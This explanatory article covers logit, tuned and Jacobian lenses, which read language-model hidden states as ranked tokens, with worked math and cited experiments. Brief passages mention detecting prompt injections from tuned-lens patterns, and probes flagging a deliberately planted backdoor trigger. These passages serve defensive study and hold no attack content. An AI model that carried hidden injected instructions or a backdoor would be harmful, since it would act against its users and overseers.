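# Reading a language model's internal states as tokens, and what the readings show about its reasoning

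## What does it mean to read a model's internal state as words?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Between input and output, the program works only with long lists of numbers, which people can't understand just by reading them. Since 2020, researchers have built several methods that turn such a list into a ranked list of words. Such a method is called a lens, and the ranked list is its readout.

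The prompt about legs is a convenient test case because answering it seems to take two steps, from webs to a spider and from a spider to 8. "Spider" is an intermediate concept that the model must work out, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. The paper's readouts from the middle of the computation include "spider". Anthropic's companion post for lay readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), calls the word a "stepping stone". The readout alone is not enough to establish that it is one, for reasons that depend on what a lens is applied to.

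### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT*, 2020). At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "webs is", the token with the highest score is "8".

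The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. From then on it keeps one such vector at every token position. This is the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model, and each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, while $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP. After the last layer, the vector is the original one plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, but all the layers pass information through it. What one layer adds stays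 there unless a later layer cancels it.

A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, and a lens takes one hidden state at a time. If every word of the spider prompt is a single token, the prompt has 11 positions, so the largest GPT-2 would produce 528 hidden states before answering. Each readout therefore applies only to a particular layer and position. For example, "spider" might appear in the readout at "webs" in layer 20 but not at "is" in the same layer.

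Attention is the only way information moves between positions. The vector at "is" starts out containing nothing about webs or legs. Attention heads, which work in parallel inside each layer, take information from the residual stream at earlier positions and write it into the one at "is". The MLP then works on each position separately, and it is often where the model retrieves facts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One guess about this prompt is that attention gathers "spins" and "webs" and an MLP supplies "spider", but somebody would have to check it.

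The model ends with the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of its row with the last hidden state, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as the row. The model therefore has a built-in translation from numbers into words for its last layer, but a lens has to supply one for the earlier layers. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the same unembedding matrix to the earlier hidden states. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" to warn that the method shows some of what is in a hidden state and probably misses other things.

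### Why a concept can be a direction

If the residual stream represents concepts, directions are a better place to look for them than any of its 1,600 individual numbers. We have no reason to expect, for example, that one number rises whenever the text mentions spiders. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate every vector in the stream, rotate all the matrices that read from or write to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour in which every individual number had changed. The rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so directions keep their relationships to one another.

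Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. A hidden state is then approximately a weighted sum of directions for concepts such as "animal", "spider" and "a number comes next", and its dot product with a direction roughly measures how much of that concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can detect a concept that lies along a direction in one step, whereas a concept stored in a curved arrangement would take several.

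The best-known example of concepts represented as directions comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors scored 75% on tests of such analogies but below 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak version is easier to defend, but we can infer little from it about any particular concept, because finding a direction for one concept in one model doesn't show that other concepts or models have one.

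A lens gives each token one direction at each layer, called its lens vector. Reading a word this way therefore relies on the weak version holding for that word, in that model, at that layer. This seems plausible for "spider" but may not be true for numbers such as 8.

### More directions than dimensions

A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, but GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and there are also concepts that no single token names. If the directions only need to be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such directions to store more features (roughly, concepts that the network represents) than they have dimensions.

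Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network can represent five features in only two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. If features are rarely present together, these false signals seldom add up, and the network can filter out most of them.

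In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied how many dimensions are needed to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once and a dot product must recover each to within a fixed error. They proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and that the number can't be much smaller. Because it grows only logarithmically with $m$, a model can store an enormous number of features. However, doubling the number that can be active at once takes about four times the dimensions.

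The analysis also distinguishes the direction along which a layer stores a feature from the direction that best detects it. To measure "cat" without interference from "happy", the detecting direction for "cat" must be at right angles to the storing direction for "happy". The angle between the two storing directions may be much smaller. So a direction that reliably detects "spider" in a hidden state need not be the right one to add to the state to introduce that feature.

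Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues stress that this can arise in other ways. If the hypothesis is right, every score in a readout is partly due to other concepts, and a moderate score for "spider" could come from "web" or "insect".

### Tools for reading and changing a hidden state

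Besides lenses, researchers can use probes to look for a concept. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some property from hidden states. Its success can depend on which property is chosen. In a study that Lee and colleagues recount, probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello scored only 62 to 75% at telling white pieces from black, but 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The first probes did poorly because the network encoded the board relative to the current player, not by colour.

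A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labeled data, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. The directions have no names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each one and decide what it stands for. A lens readout is appealing largely because its items are already named, but the names can only be tokens.

Two further tools change the hidden state. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Ablation removes a component from the computation to see what changes; for a direction, it subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

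$$h \;\to\; h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

In both cases the model then carries on with the altered vector, and the researcher compares its answer with the original one.

### Four questions about one word

Suppose we apply a lens to the hidden state at "is" halfway through the model's layers, and "spider" tops the list of tokens it returns. The word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the lens hasn't just picked up a copy of an input token or an early version of the output. Something in the model has linked the prompt to spiders. But this could be a mere association, which any system would learn from text where "spider" and "webs" often appear together, and it may play no part in producing the 8.

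A probe can show whether a concept is present about as well as a lens can, provided it scores higher than a probe trained on random labels, since a flexible enough classifier can fit even random labels. For some purposes, knowing that the concept is present is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a deliberately planted bad behaviour, set off by a trigger in the prompt, where simple probes separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. Such a probe can serve as an alarm even if nobody knows what the signal it detects does inside the model.

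Every token in the vocabulary has a rank in every readout, so the presence of "spider" in the list is informative only if it ranks high. A concept can be present in the hidden state without being prominent. For example, a probe built to detect spiders might succeed on a hidden state whose top tokens are all about counting. Rank also only compares tokens with one another, so it doesn't show how much of the hidden state the top token accounts for.

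A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use, such as leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work with probes had largely assumed the model uses what they find. Anthropic compares unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses.

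A probe can read information correctly from a model's internal state even when much of what the probe relies on has little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that distinguished true from false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, and broke it down into sparse autoencoder features. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that most affected the model's behaviour overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating shared features flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for features picked at random.

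Testing whether the model uses a concept requires changing its internal state and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after the concept is ablated, the model may still have been using it, because it can hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the answer by another path. A changed answer is better evidence. In the spider prompt, replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6.

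Showing that the model uses "spider" to reach its answer only partly explains that answer. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity, how much of a behaviour is lost when one removes a component, from sufficiency, how much of it survives when one keeps that component and replaces everything else with neutral values. "Spider" could score well on necessity and badly on sufficiency. Without it, the model may no longer reach 8, but the same "spider" would serve just as well for a question about what the animal eats. Something else in the hidden state has to carry the request for a number of legs, and some later layer has to combine the two. The word "spider" at the top of a readout doesn't identify what carries the request or which layer combines them.

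## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens work?

The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the last one. nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 with readouts from GPT-2, and both the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are attempts to improve on it. For the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

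Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies to its last hidden state before unembedding it. Both are already part of the model, so the lens needs no training.

Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that hidden states have only two numbers and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "spider" with the vector (1, 0), "eight" with (0, 1) and "the" with (−1, 0). If the hidden state at some middle layer is $h = (0.5, 2)$, its dot products with the three vectors are 0.5, 2 and −0.5. The softmax raises $e$ to each score, giving 1.65, 7.39 and 0.61, and divides each result by their total. The probabilities are about 0.17 for "spider", 0.77 for "eight" and 0.06 for "the". Someone who looked only at the top word, "eight", would miss that the state also partly encodes "spider".

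### Why a middle layer is readable at all

The last hidden state $h_L$ is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. Without the rescaling, the final scores split in the same way:

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + W_U \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The logit lens computes the first term on the right, which is the part of the final scores already in place at layer $\ell$. The readout is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing, but they usually add something. If they add (2, −1) in the toy case, the last hidden state is (2.5, 1) and the model outputs "spider" after all.

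This algebra holds for any model with a residual stream, but it doesn't guarantee that the middle readouts make sense. *interpreting GPT* points out that if each layer rotated the vectors in a new way, the unembedding matrix would produce gibberish at every layer except the last. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. First, a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. One weight of 4 adds 16 to that sum, while four weights of 1 add 4, so weight decay encourages many small changes over one large one.

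In 2023, the team that built the tuned lens, from the research organisations EleutherAI and FAR, switched off the 32 layers of the open model Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Switching off the first layer seriously damaged the model's predictions, but switching off any other layer barely affected them. This is what we'd expect if neighbouring layers use nearly the same coordinates, though small differences between neighbours can still add up over 20 or 30 layers.

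### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every second layer. The earliest readouts were sometimes nonsense. After them came words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. For example, after "an aut" the readouts contained "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175" they contained "million", but the model ended up predicting a comma, and the real next word was "billion". By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice was usually somewhere near the top of the list.

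The input tokens were much harder to find. After the first layer, the readout already resembled the final output more than the input, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from one to the other across the layers. An addendum to the post qualifies this, noting that input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in such a large vocabulary.

A readout at one position can miss information that the model has available there, as one of the post's examples shows. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". At the position where it made this prediction, the word ranked low until the last few layers, but the model must have kept information about the word somewhere to copy it. The word did keep a strikingly high rank through the layers at the position of the first "plasma", and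 attention can fetch information from an earlier position at a late layer.

### The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer

The logit lens works less well on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, and found that some became much easier to interpret with a modified decoder. The EleutherAI and FAR team found a different problem in BLOOM 560M, an open multilingual model, where the logit lens gave the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions.

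*Tuned Lens*, the software documentation from FAR and EleutherAI, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. In the toy case, an earlier layer might hold the state (0.5, 2) rotated by a quarter turn, as (−2, 0.5), and a later layer might rotate it back. The rotated state contains the same information, but its scores are −2 for "spider", 0.5 for "eight" and 2 for "the", so the logit lens ranks "the" first, with a probability of 0.81.

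The tuned lens therefore translates the hidden state before unembedding it:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the state, and the vector $b_\ell$, called the bias, shifts it by a fixed amount. Together they form an affine map, and each layer has its own. If $A_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged and $b_\ell$ is zero, the result is the logit lens. For the largest GPT-2, each $A_\ell$ contains 2.56 million numbers.

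Training sets these numbers while the model itself stays fixed. The model reads ordinary text, and the training procedure adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_t p_{\text{final}}(t)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{final}}(t)}{p_\ell(t)}$$

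The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the toy model's final probabilities are 0.17, 0.77 and 0.06, the divergence for the rotated layer is about 1.37 under the logit lens. Training could reduce it to zero by learning an $A_\ell$ that rotates the state back by 90 degrees. Training needs no labeled data, because the target is the model's own output. The team could train lenses for every layer of a model in under an hour on one server with eight graphics processors.

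In the model that *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines, decoding the middle layers with the raw unembedding matrix had an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08. A learned linear lens raised it to between 0.30 and 0.36.

### How the team tested the tuned lens

The EleutherAI and FAR researchers tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters from several families, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, Pythia and OPT. They found that it was more reliable than the logit lens and that its readouts better predicted the model's final output.

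The tuned lens can be used on models whose output the logit lens predicts badly, such as GPT-Neo. Earlier researchers had used the logit lens to study models given prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. They found that predictions from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final ones, as if the later layers were copying the mistakes. This experiment was impossible on GPT-Neo with the logit lens, but researchers later ran it on GPT-Neo-2.7B with the tuned lens and got a similar result. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance level by the last one.

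The team also used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, and trained a detector to flag unusual patterns. The detector was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler method that measured how unusual a middle layer's hidden states were did at least as well on almost every task, and the tuned lens clearly beat it on only one.

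The researchers ran two further tests of whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. In the first, they searched Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the lens's output. They erased a direction by setting its amount in each hidden state to the average, then measured how much the lens's output changed. Next they erased the same directions inside the model and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

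In the second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers checked whether the lens's readout and the model's output also change in the same way. They found the ten directions that most affected the lens's readout, and replaced the part of a hidden state along those directions with the corresponding part from another text. They then compared the resulting changes in the readout and the output. The changes agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. These results are good reasons to trust the tuned lens as a forecast of the output, but they don't show that the model uses any particular word in the readout, because the tests concern directions that the researchers found by their effect on the whole distribution.

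*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) has since checked such forecasts independently and in another way. The researchers first applied the tuned lens to multiple-choice questions (options A to D) and sentiment questions ("positive" or "negative"). The valid options rose to the top of the readouts in roughly the first half of the layers. After that, the top choice kept changing on the multiple-choice questions, but on the sentiment questions it was, on average, "positive" until the last layer. The researchers then copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into Pythia-6.9B while it was answering a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". This change in the type of answer came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated, although the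 copying experiment didn't use the lens.

### A good forecast can be a poor reading

FAR and EleutherAI's documentation describes the tuned lens as showing the best prediction possible from a layer's hidden state. This differs from showing what the state contains now. Suppose the toy model's state at an early layer is (2, 0.5), which is mostly "spider", and its later layers usually turn such a state into (0.5, 2). The logit lens gives "spider" at the early layer. A tuned lens can do better on its training objective by learning to swap the two numbers, and it then gives "eight". This matches the model's output, but the intermediate concept, "spider", is now ranked second.

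*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt where the model has to get from Mars to the answer "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward, with "Mars" ranked lower in some of them. The logit lens shows only meaningless fragments such as "vah" until about 58%, then "Mars", and then "red". In Anthropic's tests, the tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's output at every layer, but it recovered fewer known intermediate concepts than the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens recovered more than either.

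*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, explains the problem with fitting a linear map from a middle layer to the last one. If a middle layer represents basketball, the best guess about the last layer includes whatever the model tends to compute from basketball in the layers between. The map learns these associations along with the translation between the layers' coordinates, and the training objective doesn't separate the two.

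This makes some findings with the tuned lens hard to interpret. In *Legible Transformers*, a circuit linking "best" to "worst" became visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. The paper takes this to mean that the earlier layers already contain "worst" in rotated form. That may be right, but the lens could instead have learned that states containing "best" tend to lead to "worst" in such contexts. Distinguishing the two explanations would require intervening on the state at those layers.

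The bias causes a related difficulty in the earliest layers. Among readouts that are the same for every input, the one with the lowest average KL divergence is the model's average output distribution, which consists mostly of very common words. So a lens that can't extract much from a hidden state gets the lowest divergence by listing common words. Anthropic found that this is close to what happens in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Without the bias, the tuned lens gave almost the same readouts as the logit lens there, so almost none of its advantage came from the input.

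Gupta and colleagues interpret a similar pattern differently, concluding that the model starts with statistical guesses and then refines them. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. The researchers also ran checks on the lens and took the results as confirmation that the early readouts reflect the hidden states. Anthropic's result comes from a different model, so it doesn't refute theirs, but a "guess" that is identical for every input could be produced by the lens rather than the model.

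The logit lens can show intermediate concepts even though the unembedding matrix it uses is meant for predicting the next token. The review explains this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball", although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". In other contexts, the same concept does lead the model to output the word next. If the model represents the concept by one consistent direction, that direction should be at least partly aligned with the word's row in the unembedding matrix, so the lens can detect the concept even where the word isn't about to come up.

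### How researchers use the two lenses now

The logit lens is still widely used, partly because it takes very little compute. Anthropic calls it very useful in practice, but reports that in its experience the tuned lens added no useful signal beyond the other two methods. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens to study how a model learns to answer questions that require an intermediate step. Early in training, the answer already had a substantial probability before the intermediate concept had clearly formed, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Later in training, the concept had formed by layer 5, and the answer's probability started to rise at layer 6. The paper then uses the lens's result to choose which hidden state to intervene on.

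A negative result with the logit lens is harder to interpret than a positive one. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) had GPT-2 answer questions from several documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was in the middle, the correct token took more layers to go from first ranking highest to staying there. But Kongmanee warns that when the logit lens gives the correct answer a low score at a layer, other methods may still be able to decode it from that layer.

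The tuned lens is still useful for studying how a prediction develops, as Gupta and colleagues do. Some researchers also use it to look for intermediate concepts. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies it at every layer, because the layer where such a concept is strongest varies between questions and models, and records the rank of the first token of the concept's name. A high rank suggests that the concept is present, but a low rank could mean either that it is absent or that the lens has ranked its next-token prediction higher.

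## How does the Jacobian lens find words the model is ready to say?

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and the tuned lens learns the translation that best predicts the model's output. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gets its translation by calculating how much a slight change in a hidden state would change the model's later states, averaged over many texts. It lists words that a hidden state tends to make the model say, at the current position or a later one, even if the model never says them in that text.

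### What a Jacobian measures

Suppose we add a tiny vector $\delta$ to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let the model carry on. The last hidden state at that position shifts slightly. Later positions can take information from position $t$ through attention, so the last hidden states there may shift as well. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift at position $t'$ is very nearly a matrix times $\delta$:

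$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

This matrix is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the last hidden state changes as the $j$-th number of the earlier one increases. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix is 1,600 by 1,600. The later layers are nonlinear, so the same small change can have different effects in different texts. Each text therefore has its own Jacobian for every layer and pair of positions.

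### Why the method averages over texts

Strengthening "spider" in a hidden state should make "8" more likely if the text asks about legs. If the text asks what the animal eats, the same change should make "insects" more likely. A Jacobian computed on a single text therefore mixes the model's general readiness to say "spider" with whatever that text uses the concept for. To isolate the general readiness, Gurnee and colleagues average over source positions $t$, over target positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and over a collection of prompts:

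$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Few texts include a question about the number of legs, so the effect on "8" mostly disappears from the average. The effect on the word "spider" should recur in any text that might later name the animal.

The toy model with two numbers per hidden state shows how the cancelling works. Suppose its Jacobians in two texts are the matrices on the left:

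$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0.6&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In both texts, the later layers move the first number into the second place and the second into the first. Raising the first number also raises the first number of the last state in one text and lowers it in the other. These two effects cancel in the average, which therefore only swaps the two numbers.

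For some purposes, the Jacobian for a single text is more useful than an average. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered the gradient computation so that the Jacobian for one input reproduces the model's prediction on that input almost exactly. The averaged Jacobian can't reproduce individual predictions this closely and isn't designed to.

An average can also be unlike anything that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found this in four open models, where the average Jacobian stretches directions quite differently from the individual ones. They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

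$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the last hidden states. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the fraction left after averaging over later positions within a text, and $\rho_c(v)$ is the fraction left after averaging over texts. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the toy case, changing the first number has an effect of size 1.17 in each text, but the effect averaged over texts has size 1, so $\rho_c$ is about 0.86.

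The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, steady from one position to the next and similar across texts. A document's topic might have such effects. The grammatical type of the current word changes too fast, so its effects at different positions tend to cancel. The absence of grammar from a readout is therefore poor evidence that the hidden state contains no information about it.

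Ostrow and colleagues checked this on small transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them by persistence in every training run. When they differed only in speed, it ranked the slowest first in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. In all four real language models, the lens's directions were more coherent than random ones, but this evidence is more limited because they used only one layer of each model and one dataset to fit the lenses.

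### Why later positions count

A model trained to predict the next token also stores information it doesn't need for that prediction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why. Predictions at later positions depend, through attention, on the hidden states at earlier ones. Training to improve the later predictions therefore also changes what the model computes at earlier positions, an effect known as pre-caching. When Rofin and colleagues blocked this training signal in small transformers, the models never learned to solve a toy task that required finding which tokens most often followed "A".

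Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* applies the same idea to "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", four positions before it can use the word. A Jacobian from "Jordan" to the output at the same position might miss the concept, but one from "Jordan" to the output at "of" should pick it up, since strengthening "basketball" at "Jordan" makes the model more likely to say it after "of".

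It is less clear how much the later positions contribute in practice. Anthropic tried a version of the lens that uses only the present position, and Nanda notes that it did only slightly better than the logit lens on Anthropic's tests. He concludes that the later positions explain most of the full lens's advantage over the logit lens. He adds that, according to the Anthropic team, the present-only version still looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers, which the tests may not capture.

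Results on another model point to a more even split. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built lenses for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They scored how widely a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens across layers and positions. Averaged over six kinds of task, the full lens scored 18.7, a present-only lens 17.1 and a later-only lens 15.0. But on questions that need an intermediate step, where Nanda's explanation should apply best, the later-only lens scored 16.8, about the same as the full lens at 16.6, while the present-only lens scored 13.3.

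### From a hidden state to a list of words

To read a hidden state, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with the single matrix $J_\ell$ and then unembeds as usual:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the toy model, the logit lens reads the state $h = (0.5, 2)$ as "eight" with a probability of 0.77. The averaged Jacobian from above turns this state into $Jh = (2, 0.5)$. Ignoring the rescaling as before, the scores are now 2 for "spider", 0.5 for "eight" and −2 for "the", which give probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The readings differ because this layer stores "spider" in its second number, whereas the last layer stores it in the first.

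The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the lens vectors. At this layer of the toy model, the lens vector for "spider" is (0, 1), and its dot product with $h$ is again 2. The J-space is Anthropic's name for the set of hidden states that are weighted sums of a few lens vectors, with no negative weights.

*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on a version of the spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The logit lens shows possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers, and "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. "Spiders" would be an odd next word in this sentence, but it names the concept needed to complete it.

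A model can be ready to say a word without being about to say it, and Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the lens vector for "lightning" to the hidden states throughout the user's message. When the model later had to name the thought, it reported lightning, but the addition didn't make it say the word any earlier in its reply. They tested 100 concepts in all, and the model reported the planted one in most trials.

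### Computing the matrices

For a model whose hidden states have $d$ numbers, the procedure is:

1. Run the model once on a text of 128 tokens and keep the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Choose one of the $d$ numbers in the last hidden state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Run backpropagation, the method that training uses to find slopes, from this sum. One backward pass gives the slope of the sum with respect to every number in every stored hidden state.
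4. At each layer, average the slopes over positions. This gives one row of the layer's matrix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other numbers, then repeat everything for the other texts and average the matrices.

A hidden state can't affect earlier positions, so the sum in step 2 includes only the effects on the same position and later ones. Each backward pass also yields a row for every layer, so fitting all the layers takes little more work than fitting the first.

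*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out two differences between Anthropic's published formula and its code. The code sums over later positions, while the formula averages over them. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the results differ only by a constant factor, which the rescaling before unembedding removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, where hidden states have unusual statistics because many attention heads attend to those positions by default.

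Skipping positions can matter a lot on some models. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, skipping the first 32 positions rather than none improved the lens's median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the lens still did far worse than the logit lens.

Anthropic's standard lens uses 1,000 texts. At the width of the largest GPT-2, that would take 1.6 million backward passes, although one can run many of them together. Far fewer texts are enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on 10 texts already recovered intermediate concepts better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more texts improved it only modestly. Nanda says that even a single text gave respectable results in Anthropic's tests. His team used 25 texts for its main lens, on Qwen 3.6 27B. It also fitted a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters on four texts, in about an hour on eight H200 graphics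 processors.

Larger fits take a lot of compute. The notes to *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a published lens for a model with 6,144 numbers per hidden state, report about 526 seconds per text on a machine with eight H200s. That fit handled 64 dimensions at a time, so each text took 96 backward passes, and two such machines ran for more than 18 hours each. Once the matrices exist, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

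### Variants of the lens

The formula measures effects on the last hidden state, but for Sonnet 4.5 Gurnee and colleagues use the state one layer earlier. Including the final layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities. The choice of target matters more for looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a lens aimed at the final state failed on both looped models tested, but gave usable readouts when aimed at a state that the source could reach.

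Another variant holds the attention pattern fixed. A small change to a hidden state can alter both what attention copies from a position and which positions it copies from, and this variant ignores the second effect. In Anthropic's tests on Sonnet 4.5, it sometimes gave lens vectors with a larger effect on the model's output. Otherwise the variants performed similarly, whether the team combined the Jacobians by mean or by median. Changing the mix of texts brought no meaningful improvement.

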